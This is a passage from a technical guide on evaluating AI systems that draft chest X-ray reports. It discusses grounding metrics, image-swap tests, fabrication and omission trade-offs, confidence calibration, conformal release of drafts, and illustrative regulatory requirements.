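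The reference report entails three of the four draft sentences, so logical precision is 75%. The draft entails three of the five reference sentences, so logical recall is 60%. Three draft sentences have boxes. Two of those have correct text, but only the effusion sentence also has a correct box, so grounding precision is 1/2 and spatial precision is 1/3. The oversized box does not lower recall because it covers the whole opacity, so grounding recall is 2/2 and spatial recall is 2/3. A specification that set a minimum only for recall would reward a system for drawing a box around the entire chest.

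None of these calculations uses the image. If the nodule is real and the radiologist missed it, RadFact counts the draft's most valuable sentence as a fabrication. If the radiologist reported an effusion that isn't there, a draft that repeats the mistake scores better than one that corrects it. A true remark that the radiologist left out, such as "The ribs are intact", also counts against the draft. RadFact gives every sentence the same weight, so omitting the old rib fracture lowers the score as much as omitting a pneumothorax.

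A draft report could also name the wrong diagnosis without lowering its RadFact score. Before RadFact can score an ordinary prose report, a language model has to split it into single findings, and the model is instructed to leave out interpretation. Bannur and colleagues found that this step removed over 96% of the mentions of pneumonia.

MAIRA-2's results show why the scores need to be read together. On GR-Bench, a private American test set, logical precision was 74.1% and grounding precision 68.8%, but spatial precision was only 33.5%. On the Spanish set PadChest-GR, the figures were 56.0%, 80.2% and 37.1%. Dividing spatial precision by grounding precision suggests that the text was correct in about half of the sentences with boxes. Logical precision across all sentences was higher, probably in large part because of easy negatives such as "No pneumothorax".

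A thoracic radiologist who reviewed 20 of the GR-Bench drafts was more generous and accepted 123 of 135 sentences unchanged. RadFact may penalise many harmless differences from the reference, or this reader may have been lenient; 20 drafts are too few to tell. Of the 25 corrections, 15 were for omissions, which have no sentence to attach a box to. MAIRA-2 is now two years old, and its scores are a poor guide to current products, though its definitions have lasted better.

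### Comparisons and citations

Some statements need support from the record. If the system received no prior study, "Unchanged since the previous study" is a fabrication whatever the image shows. Bannur and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 2,181 studies of patients who had a prior. An early version of MAIRA-2 could get information about the prior from the earlier image and report or from the comparison line of the current report. The researchers removed these inputs in turn and had a language model count the drafts that mentioned a comparison.

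| What the model received | Drafts that mention a comparison |
|---|---|
| Prior and comparison line | 85.6% |
| Comparison line only | 72.9% |
| Prior only | 71.2% |
| Neither | 38.6% |
| Neither, in training or in the test | 75.8% |

With neither input, the share should be close to zero, but nearly two in five drafts still referred to a study the model did not have. Training on priors clearly helped, since a model that had never received them mentioned comparisons twice as often. The second row matters to hospitals because it corresponds to an ordinary technical fault, in which the archive fails to deliver the old images but the accompanying text still mentions them.

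Ordinary software can prevent much of this. If the input contains no prior, the software can withhold any draft that uses words such as "unchanged" or "increased". If there is a prior, it can require each comparison to give the prior's date. But "Unchanged since 3 March" would pass this check even if the opacity had doubled since then. Radiologists have to compare the two images to catch that error.

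Citations look like a more general solution, but they help only if they lead to the right patient. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) describes a system that searches 2,696 chest X-rays for images similar to the new one, drafts an impression from the reports of the closest matches, and cites them as "Case 1", "Case 2" and so on. Average citation coverage was 0.867, and the refusal rate was 0.000.

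Coverage here is the share of expected case markers that appear in the draft, and those markers cite other patients' cases. If a draft reads "Mild bibasilar atelectasis" (slight collapse at the bottom of both lungs) and cites two cases, the citations show only that two other patients had atelectasis. Coverage would be just as high if this patient had none.

The refusal rate isn't reassuring either. The system is meant to refuse when no case is similar enough. In use, it searches by image alone, and in Samanta's retrieval test, image-only search found at least one case with a matching abnormality among the top five for only 63.3% of queries. Searches that also used report text scored above 95%, but a new study has no report yet. If the studies in the refusal test were similar to those in the retrieval test, the system drafted many impressions from cases that shared none of the patient's abnormalities.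 It did refuse a photograph of something other than a chest, so the threshold can exclude gross mistakes. Samanta calls citation coverage an imperfect proxy for correctness, and no radiologist formally reviewed the drafts.

### Harrison.Rad 1.5 and the right region

A developer can also use a model's internal calculations to try to work out which parts of the image it relied on. For Harrison.Rad 1.5, Mall and colleagues mapped the regions the model attended to (those it gave most weight) while answering a question. They counted a hit when the attended region fell within the reference region for the finding. On MS-CXR, a public set of chest X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists, the hit rate was 90.2%, but the model answered only 61.2% of the questions correctly. On FracAtlas, a set of bone X-rays with marked fractures, the hit rate was lower, at 78.7%, but the model answered 90.2% of the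 questions correctly.

The company takes the chest result as evidence of "genuine visual grounding". It argues that the map cannot be a mere rationalisation of the answer, because it stays in the right place even when the answer is wrong. Mall and colleagues compare these wrong answers to the errors of a radiologist who looks straight at an abnormality and misjudges it. They say that in the fracture cases the model's attention sometimes missed the relevant area, as when a radiologist never looks at the fracture.

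The opposing reading is that the map may be in the right place for reasons unrelated to the patient. Many chest findings have a usual location, so if the question names the finding, a map that always highlighted the lung bases for "effusion" would often score a hit. Mall and colleagues do not report how well such a fixed map would do. The fracture result is also a problem for the company. The model answered 90.2% of the cases correctly and the map hit the fracture in 78.7% of the same cases, so in at least 11.5% the answer was correct but the map missed the fracture. In those cases, either the model relied on something else in the image, or the map does not show what it relied on.

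Mall and colleagues call these methods exploratory and accept that attention weights alone are not faithful explanations. The hit rate is reasonable evidence about location, weak evidence that the model used the image, and even weaker evidence that the answer is correct. At least 29% of MS-CXR cases had the right region but a wrong answer, so a well-placed highlight is no reason for a radiologist to trust the sentence beside it.

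### Withholding and swapping the image

A more direct test is to change only the image and see whether the output changes. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with eight openly available systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions. In one condition, they replaced the X-ray with another patient's that had the opposite label for the finding, so a correct answer should change. In another, the replacement had the same label, so the answer should stay the same. Subtracting the share of answers that changed in the second condition from the share that changed in the first shows how far the answers follow the finding rather than reacting to any new image.

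| System | Correct answers that changed, opposite label | Correct answers that changed, same label | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (classifier, image only) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

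The differences include only cases with results for both swaps, so one differs slightly from the result of simple subtraction. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "Yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when it shouldn't have as when it should. The other three vision-language models used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when it was replaced with one that had the opposite label.

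That last figure is not as bad as it sounds, because even RAD-DINO, which receives only the image, kept 40% of its correct answers. Some findings are subtle, and the labels, which come from reports, contain errors. A specification that required a change in 100% of cases would fail every system. A fairer standard is how often radiologists change their answer on the same pairs of images. In a separate comparison on 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored 50% to 73%.

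The remaining two systems were language models that received only the question. One of them, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3% overall, ahead of two models that received the image. It scored 91.8% on the questions from MS-CXR, where every finding asked about is present, so a system can score 100% by always answering "Yes". This also weakens the Harrison.Rad 1.5 result, because MS-CXR can't be used to check where the maps would point when the finding is absent.

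Lotfinia and colleagues also removed the image altogether. Gemma-4-26B then declined every question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen3-VL-32B kept answering and reproduced 64.3% of its earlier correct answers. In a hospital, a failed file transfer can leave an image missing, and a fluent draft would hide the fault. Withholding the image is the easiest test in this section to run, and there is no good reason for a drafting system to fail it.

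A drafting system also receives text, and it can rely on that text instead of the image. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) put 14 questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays to MedGemma-27B, then swapped the image and asked again. Swapping the image changed 20.94% of answers when the input contained no report, but only 4.26% when it contained the original report. The effect also appeared in the three models they tested from other families.

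Most of these answers did not need to change, because nearly all the replacement images came from the same patient and the label for the finding changed in only about a fifth of the trials. But even in those trials the answers changed no more often than in the rest (4.30% against 4.81%, with a slightly different prompt). The swap often shifted the probabilities of "yes" and "no" without changing which was higher, so the model did not ignore the image completely. In a smaller version of the test, warning the model in the prompt that the report might be wrong made no measurable difference.

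Drafting systems never receive the finished report of the study they are describing, so the effect may be smaller in practice. They do receive old reports, which could lead a model to report pneumonia that has since cleared and does not appear on the new image. Testers who supply only images would never see this problem. Both experiments also used short questions, whereas a drafting model chooses which findings to mention. The same methods can be used to test draft reports, but the percentages may differ.

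### Fewer fabrications, more omissions

Developers can reduce fabrication by making a system more reluctant to report findings, but the system may then miss more real ones. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) measured both kinds of error. It tested six models with three kinds of request for each of 856 chest X-rays, producing 15,408 outputs. Depending on the model, 61.9% to 82.3% of outputs contained a fabrication or an omission. The models most often fabricated common findings such as lung opacity, and they missed 71.2% of the pneumothoraces.

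The errors were most severe on normal images. On those, 51.9% got the highest severity grade, meaning they could lead to the wrong treatment, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% on abnormal images. This may be partly because one of the three requests was for a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the image, which invites speculation when nothing is wrong. Qwen2-VL was an exception and made severe errors more often on abnormal images. Most of the models were general-purpose, and several were old and compressed, so the rates are probably higher than those of a specialised drafting system. The result is still a good reason to test normal studies separately, because a random sample from an intensive care unit may contain very few of them.

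As a remedy, Wang and Li had the models vote and kept a finding only if enough of them reported it.

| Models that must report the finding | Fabrication rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least 2 | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least 3 | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least 4 | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| At least 5 | 0.0% | 80.8% |

With a threshold of four, the system would meet a 1% limit on fabrication but omit almost three-quarters of the findings. Giving more weight to models whose stated confidence was more reliable produced a better compromise, with 9.9% fabrication and 35.8% omission, but did not remove the trade-off. Wang and Li also suggest flagging long outputs for review, because these contained more errors. Much of that pattern reflects the type of request. Length predicted errors only modestly among open-ended descriptions, which are the closest of the three request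 types to a draft report.

Participants in the MHRA workshop saw the same trade-off in SmartGuideline, the guideline tool that avoided hallucinations but left some questions unanswered. Some argued that a missing answer can do as much harm as a false one, especially if the clinician does not know something is missing. The group wanted manufacturers to set acceptable hallucination rates before approval and monitor them afterwards. It also suggested that manufacturers disclose hallucination and omission rates, and the conditions that make each more likely. SmartGuideline's first-round rate of unanswered questions is 10.5% in the workshop report because that figure is based on 333 questions, rather than the 413 in the regulator's later programme report.

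### A grounding requirement in full

A grounding requirement therefore needs limits on omission as well as fabrication, and separate tests for truth, location, use of the image and use of the record. The numbers in the version below are illustrative. Where the limit is 1% and the test has 300 cases, the system must have no failures to pass. The image swap keeps the original record, so it also tests whether old text overrides the new image.

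This requirement covers draft reports on frontal chest X-rays of adults. Except where a test removes something, the system receives the earlier images and reports (priors) and clinical history that the hospital normally supplies. It meets a maximum only if the upper 95% bound on the measured rate is no higher than that maximum, and a minimum only if the lower 95% bound is no lower. To check the findings, two radiologists read 1,000 consecutive studies without seeing the drafts or the old reports of those studies, and a third settles disagreements. At most 2% of the abnormal findings in the drafts may lack support in the images. The drafts may omit at most 5% of the abnormal findings that matter for treatment, and a missing draft counts as omitting all of them. In a further 500 normal studies, at most 1% of drafts may contain an abnormality that would change treatment. Every abnormal finding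 with a definite location must have a mark on the image. For at least 90% of these findings, at least half of the mark must lie inside the region that the radiologists drew, and the mark must cover at least half of that region. To check that the drafts depend on the image, testers take 300 studies and replace each image with one from another patient of the same sex and similar age, taken from the same angle, in which a chosen finding is present instead of absent or the reverse. They leave the record unchanged. The drafts must follow the new image at least 90% as often as radiologists do on the same pairs. In 300 further tests with the image missing, the system may produce a draft in at most 1% of cases. Every comparison must give the date of a prior that the system received. In 300 studies, testers remove the priors but leave any other text that mentions them, and at most 1% of the drafts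 may then contain a comparison. The manufacturer runs all the tests before launch and after every change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software, and gives the hospital the results. The hospital repeats the tests with missing images and missing priors on its own systems before first use and after every update. If the system fails any test, the head of radiology switches off drafting for these studies the same day and keeps it off until the system passes.

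## Calibrating how certain the draft sounds

A system that meets the grounding requirement may still fabricate up to 2% of the abnormal findings in its drafts. Radiologists could catch these faster if the draft showed which statements were doubtful. A draft can express certainty through words such as "possible" and "consistent with", which are part of the sentence and so reach the doctor who ordered the examination. It can also use a number or a label, such as "confidence 0.8" or "high", which can stay beside the text where only the radiologist sees it.

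Testers can compare a stated probability directly with the share of statements that are right, but they first have to decide what probability a word like "likely" stands for. They also have to test unhedged statements, because a reader will take a plain "Pneumonia" as close to certain. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which radiologists had hedged only about 15% of the findings, so testing only hedged statements would skip most of the report.

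Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, point out that a model that learns its hedges from old reports reproduces the uncertainty of the radiologists who wrote them. Radiologists hedge about faint shadows at the lung bases, but the model may be worst at something they find easy, such as telling left from right, where it will have seen few hedges.

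### Calibration error and what it hides

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort N statements into bins by stated confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |r_m − c_m|,

where n_m is the number of statements in bin m, r_m is the share of them that are right, and c_m is their average stated confidence. An ECE of 0.10 means that stated confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error of each statement:

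Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²,

where p_i is the stated confidence, and y_i is 1 if the statement is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

Models tend to be poorly calibrated when simply asked to state their confidence as a number. Wang and Li measured expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.113 to 0.725 in five models on chest X-rays. *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) found that 33% to 46% of six models' answers about brain MRI were wrong despite stated confidence of at least 80%.

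But a low ECE doesn't prove that a system's confidence scores are useful. Suppose every report has eight negative statements ("No pneumothorax") that are right 99% of the time and two positive ones ("Right lower lobe opacity") that are right 60% of the time. Average accuracy is (8 × 99% + 2 × 60%) / 10 = 91.2%. System A assigns 91.2% confidence to every statement, while System B assigns 99% to each negative statement and 60% to each positive one.

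| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Gap on negative statements | 7.8 points too low | 0 |
| Gap on positive statements | 31.2 points too high | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| AUROC, all statements | 0.50 | 0.89 |

All of System A's statements fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy match exactly, so its pooled ECE is zero. Yet its confidence in positive findings is 31 percentage points too high. In 100 such reports, 8 of the 800 negative statements and 80 of the 200 positive ones are wrong. A radiologist could find 91% of the errors by checking only the positive statements, a fifth of the total, but System A's confidence scores don't show that these are more likely to be wrong.

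The last row, AUROC, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct statement has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score separates the two systems, but it also depends on which patients are in the test set. If all the patients were healthy and every report had ten negative statements, System B would score 0.010 without having improved. If a specification only sets a maximum Brier score, a developer can therefore meet it by adding normal studies to the test set.

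A requirement has to cover both calibration within each class of finding, with positive and negative statements assessed separately, and discrimination between correct and incorrect positive statements. System B would pass a test of calibration by class and has a high pooled AUROC, but it assigns 60% confidence to every positive finding, so its AUROC among those findings is 0.5. If it instead assigned 90% to half of them and 30% to the rest, and was right at those rates, its accuracy on positive findings would still be 60%, but its AUROC among them would be 0.81 and the radiologist would know which findings to check first.

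Splitting the statements into classes requires more data, because even perfectly calibrated confidence shows some error in a small sample. In a bin of 30 statements that are right 80% of the time, the measured share will miss the true one by about 6 points on average. With 300 statements, the gap shrinks to about 2 points. Testers can collect these statements easily by running the system on an archive and picking out the drafts that contain a rare phrase such as "possible pneumothorax". Calibration concerns how often a finding is present given what the draft states, so searching by phrase does not bias the result, provided that testers take the studies as they come and don't select them by diagnosis.

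### ConRad: training a model to state its confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a drafting model to output a confidence level along with its text. Their method, ConRad, starts from MedGemma-4B, an openly available medical model, and has four steps.

1. The model receives a patient's chest X-rays and the reason for the examination. It writes the findings and adds a whole number from 0 to 10. One version gives a single number for the report, and another gives a number after each sentence.
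2. GREEN, a scoring method that uses a language model as judge, compares the draft with the radiologist's original report. A whole report gets a score s between 0 and 1, based on matched findings and clinically significant errors. A single sentence gets 1 if the original report supports it and 0 if it does not.
3. The model earns a reward of R = 100 × [s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)], where p is its stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The sentence version averages this expression over all sentences, with the 1 or 0 in place of s.
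4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO has the model produce several outputs for the same study and makes those with higher rewards more likely. The training signal covers only the confidence numbers, because the aim is to leave the report's wording alone.

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability, s, that a sentence is right. Setting the derivative of the expected reward with respect to p to zero gives s/p = (1 − s)/(1 − p), which holds only when p = s. If a sentence has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4 = −0.67, before multiplying by 100. Stating 90% gives −0.98. The reward is far lower when the model states near-certainty and is wrong.

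For whole reports, the researchers compared ConRad with six other ways to obtain a confidence, using MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital.

| Method | Source of the confidence | ECE | Correlation with GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The untrained model states a number | 0.642 | 0.136 |
| Sequence probability | Average probability of the draft's words | 0.531 | 0.340 |
| Self-consistency | Agreement between several drafts of one study | 0.436 | 0.333 |
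| P(True) | Probability of "true" when the model judges its own report | 0.399 | 0.166 |
| Supervised training | The model learns to write out GREEN scores | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| Trained probe | A small network reads the model's internal state | 0.121 | 0.372 |
| ConRad | Reinforcement learning | 0.106 | 0.431 |

ConRad scores better in both columns, but the ECE column deserves little weight. ConRad's reports had an average GREEN score of 0.252, so a system that answered "3 out of 10" every time would have had an ECE of about 0.05, half of ConRad's. Like System A's, its answers would carry no information. The correlation of 0.431 is better evidence because a constant answer cannot produce a correlation. It is moderate, and its confidence interval overlaps with that of the trained probe.

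The setup with the probe also produced better drafts, which scored 0.299 on GREEN. Asking MedGemma to state a confidence lowered the score of its reports from 0.283 to 0.257 before any training, and ConRad did not recover the loss. A manufacturer who adds a stated confidence to a product should therefore repeat the accuracy tests with that feature switched on.

A confidence score for each sentence would help a radiologist more, but it is harder to get right. ConRad lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.438 to 0.239 and raised the AUROC from 0.558 to 0.633. Bani-Harouni and colleagues then kept only the sentences with confidence scores above a set threshold.

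| Sentences kept | Number | Supported by the original report |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 42.1% |
| Confidence 6 or more | 4,634 | 47.1% |
| Confidence 8 or more | 2,106 | 56.0% |
| Confidence 10 | 53 | 64.2% |

The share of supported sentences rises with confidence. But only 64% of sentences with the top confidence score of 10 were supported, so a radiologist who didn't check those would miss many errors. Part of the gap may come from GREEN, which, like RadFact, penalises true remarks missing from the original report. Deleting every sentence scored below 10 lowered the GREEN score of the remaining reports from 0.262 to 0.097, because most of the correct findings were deleted too. Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging the doubtful sentences for review instead.

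Three raters also judged every sentence in 50 reports. ConRad's report-level confidence had a correlation of 0.268 with their average ratings, compared with 0.069 for the untrained model. That is just below the roughly 0.28 needed for significance at the 5% level in a sample of 50. For predicting whether the raters found every sentence in a report acceptable, the AUROC was 0.610. On chest X-rays from another collection, IU-Xray, ConRad's ECE was 0.034, which is encouraging but open to the same objection as the other ECEs. ConRad has shown that training can make a model much less overconfident, but not yet that a radiologist can use the confidence scores to decide what to check.

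### Releasing only some of the drafts

Conformal methods choose a confidence threshold so that a stated share of the reports above it meets some criterion. This works even if the confidence score isn't calibrated. A score that predicts report quality poorly only means that fewer reports pass. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applied the idea to chest X-ray reports.

They start with a criterion for an acceptable draft and a set of past studies with radiologists' reports. The system drafts a report for each study, and software marks each draft as acceptable or not. Part of this set serves to train a predictor, which estimates from signals such as the agreement between repeated drafts whether a draft is acceptable. The remaining n drafts are the calibration set. For a new draft j, the method computes

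p_j = (1 + b_j) / (n + 1),

where b_j is the number of unacceptable calibration drafts that the predictor scored at least as high as draft j. A small p_j means that bad drafts rarely score so well. From a batch of m new drafts, the method releases the largest number k for which k drafts have a p_j of at most αk/m, where α is the tolerated share of bad reports.

In an example with 199 calibration drafts, a batch of 50 new drafts and a tolerance of 10%, a new draft has a p of (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02 if three unacceptable calibration drafts scored at least as high as it did. The limit for releasing ten drafts is 0.1 × 10/50 = 0.02. If ten drafts have a p of 0.02 or less, and no larger group of drafts meets the limit for its size, the software releases those ten. The other 40 cases go to a radiologist without a draft.

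The mathematics guarantees that, on average over many batches, at most 10% of the released drafts are unacceptable. In tests on MIMIC-CXR, the rate stayed at or below the target, and about 500 studies with reference reports were enough. But a single batch may still exceed 10%, because the guarantee covers only the average. Software that releases no drafts would also meet the guarantee, so a specification also needs a minimum share of drafts to be released.

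Much then depends on how an acceptable draft is defined. Gui and colleagues used CheXbert, a program that reads a report and labels 14 observations, and called a draft acceptable if at least 12 labels matched those of the original report. A draft can meet this criterion even if it omits a pneumothorax and invents a fracture, or calls the chest normal when the patient has a pneumothorax and nothing else. The researchers note that CheXbert can disagree with human judgement and suggest using human labels instead.

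A successor method, described by Bai and Jin (2026) in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, gives errors different weights. It assigns each draft a risk between 0 and 1 instead of classing it as acceptable or not. In their radiology test, this risk was a weighted sum of missed and false CheXbert labels. The method offers two guarantees that a careless specification could easily confuse. One limits the total risk of the released drafts divided by the number of incoming studies, and the other limits the average risk per released draft. If 100 studies arrive and the software releases five drafts with a risk of 0.8 each, the first figure is 0.04, which meets a limit of 0.05, but the second is 0.8. Only the second figure is meaningful to a doctor who receives one of those five reports. In the radiology test, the method kept both figures close to or below their targets with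 just 100 calibration reports.

It is unclear whether such guarantees hold when radiologists judge the drafts. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) had radiologists check 970 drafts, ten for each of 97 studies, against the images. The radiologists found 39.4% of the drafts admissible, meaning that they got every clinically relevant finding right. CheXbert's score for agreement on positive findings did not correlate positively with these verdicts (−0.126, with a 95% interval from −0.339 to 0.093). GREEN's correlation was much higher, at 0.700. The radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports, the kind of report that most of this research uses as its reference standard.

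Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested conformal methods of a different design, which return a set of drafts with a guarantee, at a chosen probability, that at least one is acceptable. They calibrated these methods with CheXbert and checked the results against radiologists' judgements. At a target of 70%, one method met the guarantee only by returning nearly all ten drafts. The other returned about five and reached 67% to 68%. When they required closer agreement with the original report for CheXbert to count a draft as acceptable, neither method could meet the target with any number of drafts. Reading five drafts to find a good one would not save a radiologist time. The study covers one model and one dataset, and the radiologists labelled only the cases they could finish in the time available. It did not test the release of single drafts, but it gives a strong reason to calibrate any method for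 doing so on radiologists' judgements.

All of these guarantees assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means that the order of the cases gives no clue to which are new. A hospital breaks this assumption when it buys a new X-ray machine or extends drafting from outpatients to intensive care. Suppose 5% of released drafts are bad, and then a new machine doubles the odds of a bad draft while the confidence scores within the good and bad groups are distributed as before. The share of released drafts that are bad rises to 2/21, or 9.5%, while the software's stated limit is still 5%. Bai and Jin's method can correct for a change in the mix of cases if the hospital can estimate that change. They tested it on drug discovery data and in simulations, not on radiology reports, and it would not cover an update to the drafting model itself.

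### The Harrison.Rad 1.5 confidence score

In Harrison.Rad 1.5, Mall and colleagues calculate confidence from three signals inside the model, all measured at the last word fragment of the answer. The first, attention entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the input. The second measures how much the attention heads, which are parallel parts of the network, differ in what they attend to. The third measures how unsteadily the size of the model's internal representation changes from layer to layer. A weighted sum of the three gives an uncertainty U, and the software displays the confidence, 1 − U, as HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW.

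The company also corrects for attention sinks, a few tokens with little content that often receive a large share of a language model's attention. They make attention look more focused than it is, so the software recalculates the confidence without them and shows both values.

Mall and colleagues state that the result is "not a calibrated probability of correctness". They report no ECE or AUROC for it, only a handful of examples, and leave such measurements to future work.

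| Example | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Lung mass, description | 0.81, corrected to 0.79 |
| Lung mass, "Are you sure about the size?" | 0.82, corrected to 0.80 |
| Ankle fracture, four questions | 0.82 to 0.84, corrected to 0.80 to 0.82 |
| Röntgen's 1895 X-ray of a hand, with an unusual question | 0.76 |

The published cases are too few to support the company's two conclusions. It takes the lower value for the 1895 image as a sign that the score responds to unfamiliar input, and the steady values under questioning as a sign that the model's certainty is genuine. The 1895 image had the lowest score of the published examples, but it was only 0.03 below the lowest corrected value for a clinical case, and the model's answer about it was correct. The model also mistook an apple in a synthetic chest X-ray for a breast prosthesis with high confidence. Steadiness under questioning is weak evidence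 too, because a model that is wrong about the size of a mass can repeat its mistake just as steadily.

Reading the signals at the end of the answer causes another problem for draft reports, because the whole draft gets a single number. The description of the lung mass has several sentences, including one about the mass and one about the heart, and a radiologist can't tell from 0.79 which of them to check.

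A manufacturer could calibrate this score afterwards by measuring how often answers with each score are right and displaying that percentage instead. This helps only if right and wrong answers get different scores. If nearly every clinical answer scores about 0.80, nearly all of them will show the same percentage after calibration, and the product becomes System A. A hospital should keep HIGH, MEDIUM and LOW off the screen until somebody has measured the accuracy behind each label, because a busy radiologist will take HIGH to mean they can move on.

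### What "likely" means

Calibrating a draft's wording requires a scale that links each phrase to a probability. Asking experts for these probabilities is unreliable because their answers vary too much, according to earlier work that Rabaey and colleagues review. Context also matters, since "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" express different degrees of certainty.

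Rabaey and colleagues therefore compared phrases in pairs. They collected 42 hedging phrases, of which the most common were "or", "likely", "may", "suggesting" and "cannot be excluded". Four language models each made 8,610 comparisons, choosing which of two sentences expressed more certainty when the finding was masked. The researchers ranked the phrases using a rating system from competitive gaming, treating each comparison as a match. They then converted each rank into a probability with an S-shaped curve, using radiologists' estimates for the highest- and lowest-ranked phrases to set the ends of the curve.

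Two radiologists and four other doctors checked 50 of the pairs. On average they agreed with the ranking on 78%, where guessing would give 50%. The two general practitioners, who resemble the people who act on a report, agreed with this careful ranking on 66% and 82%. A shorter list of phrases, with the meaning of each printed in the report, would probably help such readers more than a better ranking of all 42.

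The ranking shows how certain a phrase sounds, but testers need outcomes to know how often the finding is present. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to combine perceived certainty with outcomes. It treats each phrase as a spread of probabilities, taken for instance from a survey of radiologists. "Maybe" might centre on 50% and thin out towards 0% and 100%. In the ECE calculation, a statement with "maybe" then counts partly in each bin, in proportion to that spread. This avoids treating "maybe" as exactly 50% and makes the result less sensitive to the choice of bins.

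Their method can also recommend changes in wording, for radiologists and for models. It looks for the substitutions that lower the calibration error most without changing the overall mix of phrases too much. For example, it might suggest replacing 30% of the uses of "likely" with "maybe", but it does not identify which 30%. If software made the replacements at random, the words would match the outcomes better on average, but some correct findings would become vaguer and some wrong ones would stay "likely". A radiologist who receives this advice can look for the doubtful cases, but a drafting system can find them only with a confidence score that tends to be higher for correct findings than for wrong ones.

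Developers can also base a draft's hedges on measured uncertainty from the start. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model calibrated intervals for brain tumour measurements and has it choose its hedges accordingly. A radiologist who did not know which version had produced each report rated the match between hedges and intervals at 4.6 on average, compared with 2.1 when the model received no intervals. The test had only ten cases, and the reference reports followed a fixed template, but it does show that a model will match its hedges to measured uncertainty when given it. This is harder for chest X-ray findings, because many have no measurement to put an interval around.

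### A calibration requirement in full

The version below fixes a short vocabulary and tests each wording against outcomes. The numbers are illustrative.

| Wording in the draft | Share of patients who must have the finding |
|---|---|
| "Pneumothorax." | At least 90% |
| "Probable pneumothorax." | 60% to 90% |
| "Possible pneumothorax." | 20% to 60% |
| "Pneumothorax unlikely." | 2% to 20% |
| "No pneumothorax." | At most 2% |

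This requirement covers draft reports on frontal chest X-rays of adults. Drafts use only these five wordings to express certainty, and the signed report prints their meanings. Each wording's range applies separately to pneumothorax, pleural effusion and lung opacity. For each combination of wording and finding, the manufacturer runs the system on archived studies in date order and takes the first 300 statements, 4,500 in all. Without seeing the draft, two radiologists decide whether the finding was present, using the images, later scans and the patient's later clinical course. A third radiologist settles disagreements. The 95% confidence interval for the share of patients with the finding must lie inside the wording's range. For "No pneumothorax", this allows one missed case in 300.

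The wording must also tend to be more certain when a statement is correct than when it is wrong. Among statements that call a finding present, probable or possible, the lower 95% bound of the AUROC must be at least 0.70 for each of the three findings. A system that always writes "possible" scores 0.5 and fails. Testers measure the AUROC on consecutive studies until they have at least 100 patients with the finding and 50 without it.

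Before showing a draft, the software compares the findings section with the impression and withholds the draft if the impression expresses more certainty about a finding than the findings section does. It displays a confidence number or label only if the manufacturer has stated what accuracy each value represents and the value has passed the same tests as the draft's wording.

If the software uses a threshold to decide which drafts to show, it must show drafts for at least 60% of studies, and at most 5% of those drafts may contain an error that two radiologists consider relevant to treatment. The hospital sets the threshold using 500 of its own studies from the past six months, whose drafts radiologists have checked against the images. The hospital repeats this process before drafting starts in another department and after any change of X-ray machine or software version.

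After every change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software, the manufacturer repeats the wording tests and gives the hospital separate results for each wording and finding. If a wording fails, the head of radiology switches off drafting for these studies the same day. If only a number or label fails, the head of radiology has it removed from the screen, and drafting may continue. If the threshold fails, the software shows no drafts until the hospital has set a new threshold.

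## Limiting what the system reports on

The grounding and calibration requirements cover frontal chest X-rays of adults, but they do not prevent a hospital from submitting a child's X-ray or the system from producing a fluent draft report on it. The intended-use statement describes the studies, patients and findings the manufacturer vouches for. Enforcing those limits requires software that blocks anything outside them, which a product can lack even if it has an intended-use statement.

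### What the intended-use statement settles

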